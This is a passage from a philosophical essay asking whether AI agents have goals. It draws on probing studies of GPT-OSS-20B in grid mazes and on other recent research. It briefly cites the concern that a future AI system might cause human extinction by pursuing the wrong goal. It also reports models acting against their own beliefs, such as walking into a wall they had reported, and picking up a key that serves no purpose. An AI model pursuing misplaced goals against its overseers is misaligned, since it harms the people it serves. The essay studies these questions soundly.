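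Shea's own example, in a summary from April 2026, is a person who wants both food and social status. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea says he avoids gorging himself at a buffet because his friends would think less of him. If he gave up food for status at one moment and status for food the next, he would get little of either. Shea doesn't demand perfect consistency, since people are often incoherent. He treats the sophistication of a system's ways of staying coherent as one dimension of agency. He thinks this matters more as systems get better at pursuing individual goals, because they then have more ways to undermine themselves.

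A realist could object that a representation's content depends on its relations to other representations. Perhaps a state in a network counts as the goal of fixing a crash only if it fits with much else that the network represents. Realists too could then expect some coherence from any system that has goals. But the system's goals could still conflict, as when a person wants both to lose weight and to finish the cake.

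### An agent with two goals

Suppose the coding agent's next task is to improve the program, and its network contains two goal representations, one for making the program fast and one for saving memory. It could add a cache, which stores results so that the program needn't work them out again. This would make the program 40 per cent faster but use 30 per cent more memory. If the agent gives speed a weight of *w* and memory a weight of 1 − *w*, the cache is worth

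40*w* − 30(1 − *w*) = 70*w* − 30

With a weight of 0.6 on speed, the cache is worth 12, so the agent adds it. With a weight of 0.3, it is worth −9, so the agent leaves it out. Either weight gives a stable result if it stays fixed. But if the weight keeps switching between the two, the agent will keep adding and removing the cache. Each step is the best one under the weight at that moment, yet after a hundred steps the agent has achieved nothing.

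A realist who looked inside would find both goals, each affecting what the agent does. An instrumentalist would hesitate to attribute either goal to it, because "it wants a fast program" fails to predict half of its actions. She could say that it wants to alternate, but this predicts no more than saying that it alternates. Shea's requirement brings the realist closer to the instrumentalist's conclusion, since he can now say that the system has goals but is a poor agent.

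The weights the agent gives its goals needn't stay fixed. If someone doubles the computer's memory, the agent has a good reason to care less about saving memory. So judging an agent incoherent requires some view of which circumstances justify changing course, and Shea deliberately leaves "coherence" loose. But whether the agent keeps undoing its own work doesn't depend on anyone's view.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a related kind of inconsistency in real models. They gave each model the same question or task at least thirty times and split its errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Their measure is

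error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The score runs from 0, when the model always goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the score rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may score differently, but the results suggest that more capable models aren't automatically more consistent.

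A coding agent that optimized for speed in half its runs and for low memory use in the other half could score highly and never undo its own work, but it might still lack unity of purpose in Shea's sense. Whether it does depends on whether we take the agent to be the trained model or a single run of it, and Abel and colleagues include that sort of boundary in a reference frame.

### A map inside the network

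In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that a realist needs. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the problem equally hard, made no significant difference.

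They then trained probes, which are small programs that learn to extract information from a network's internal activity. One was trained to identify what was in each square of the grid. Another was trained to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route by guessing each move from the one before.

| What the probe tried to read | How often it was right |
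|---|---|
| The contents of a square | About 70%, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids |
| The next move, before the model reasoned | 41.5% |
| The next move, after the model reasoned | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves, before the model reasoned | 7.3% |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25 per cent of the time and five moves in a row about 0.1 per cent of the time. The probe's map was imprecise, but on average it put the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best moves on that map, and so were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid and not from the lack of a goal.

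The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. In open parts of a grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would fit the map by luck. About 87 per cent of the moves fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they made the probe choose a single square for the goal, although the network's information was vaguer. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but more candidates also make a match easier.

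A realist also needs more evidence than a representation of where the goal square is, since a model instructed to *avoid* that square would have to represent its position too. A representation of the model's upcoming moves is better evidence, because it concerns what the model is going to do.

A plan that a probe can read may still play no part in producing behaviour. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The experiment only partly supports realism about the model's goals. They found information that the model would need to have such a goal, but did not find a particular state that makes it head for the square.

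Hanna and Ameisen (2026) have better causal evidence in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, though for a much smaller plan. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". In the largest of the five models they studied closely, features that stood for "accountant" were already active and made "an" more likely. Switching such features off made models worse at choosing "an". Boosting them fivefold helped models that had got it wrong, while boosting random features didn't. But when the models wrote rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

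### Knowing about the wall and hitting it

A follow-up study of GPT-OSS-20B bears more directly on Shea's claim that coherence is an extra fact. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about a grid, and its choices to estimate which squares it preferred. They then calculated how much worse its move was than the best move given those beliefs and preferences, with zero being a perfect fit. Over 3,194 decisions, this gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

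The beliefs the probes could read became less precise during the reasoning, so something other than better information made the model's actions more coherent. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk through it.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after. Some of the apparent incoherence may come from a bad estimate of the model's preferences. The blocked moves don't depend on that estimate, but there are only three of them.

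The model's coherence may come partly from the reasoning it writes out. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it, even when it had been fairly confident. When they instead adjusted the network's activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than with a random adjustment.

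Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that looking inside a system can ever settle what its goals are. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They argue that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that they share no internal pattern that identifies it.

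But anyone could tell the two groups of networks apart by giving them some examples to sort. The result shows that one way of reading networks fails, not that there is no fact about what they learned. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more convincingly that goals can depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse may be looking for cheese even though it represents only something yellow, so probing its brain wouldn't reveal that its goal is cheese. Still, a goal can depend on what is in the maze without depending on an observer.

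### New situations

An instrumentalist may say that none of this matters as long as the stance predicts what the agent does. In a comment on jbkjr's essay about Dennett, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that past success is little evidence about new situations. He was discussing the argument that a future AI system might cause human extinction by pursuing the wrong goal. Nobody has observed a system in circumstances where that could happen, so the stance's past success alone is no reason to expect it to work there.

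Arghal and colleagues' experiments contain a harmless example. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time, and the hypothesis that it wanted to reach the goal square predicted nearly all its moves. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the task in the prompt was competing with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. Someone who had watched only the grids with doors couldn't have known that anything besides the door drew the model to the key.

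Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the problem can remain even when we know exactly what a system is trying to achieve. They imagine a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works for ordinary patients. Now it has to treat patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything it has done so far:

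| | Ordinary patients, treatment A | Ordinary patients, treatment B | Patients on the drug, treatment A | Patients on the drug, treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model 1 | 40% do well | 60% do well | 20% do well | 80% do well |
| Internal model 2 | 40% do well | 60% do well | 80% do well | 40% do well |

The system will choose B for ordinary patients whichever model it has. For patients on the drug, it will choose B if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2, and we can't work out which to expect from any amount of data about ordinary patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out a choice in a new setting, if we assume that the system is competent and chooses what it thinks best.

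jbkjr replied to Shah that we can require the stance to predict new situations as well as old ones. To meet that requirement, our account of the system's beliefs and goals should mirror the causes of its behaviour as closely as possible, which means making assumptions about how the system works. jbkjr thinks these assumptions explain *why* the stance succeeds and don't replace it as an account of what an agent is. Shah agreed.

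### Does the stance become a claim about mechanism?

The reply makes the stance more demanding. Saying that the medical system believes B is better for patients on the drug now implies something about what it would do with patients it has never encountered. As with Dennett's stockbroker, that claim is true or false whether or not anyone tests it.

The new requirement still isn't a claim about a particular mechanism. Two networks with quite different circuits could make the same choice for every possible patient, and someone taking the stance would treat them alike. Bellot and colleagues say they use internal models to represent how a system decides, not to describe its actual architecture. An instrumentalist can therefore accept the new requirement and still deny that a goal has to be a separate representation in the network.

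Mechanism matters more when we ask what reason we have to believe such a claim before testing it. Block's machine, which works from a list of every sensible hour-long conversation, would pass every test for an hour but could not reply after that, and the best way to foresee this is to know about the list. We can predict what strangers will do in new situations without studying their brains because they are built much like people we already know. We can't rely on that similarity with a language model. Shah mentions other kinds of evidence, such as trends across earlier systems, so knowledge of the mechanism isn't the only basis for a prediction.

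This also gives instrumentalists a reason to care about Shea's requirement. An agent with two competing goals can look unified as long as both goals lead to the same actions, as they did in the grids with doors. If researchers found something in the network that weighed the agent's goals against each other in a stable way, they would have some reason to expect its behaviour to stay coherent when the goals conflicted.

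Someone still has to choose which new situations count, because no agent is predictable in all of them. A sensible person becomes hard to predict when she has a high fever, and we don't conclude that she was never an agent. But once the situations are chosen, anyone can give GPT-OSS-20B the same grids, with the door and then without it, and count how often it goes for the useless key.
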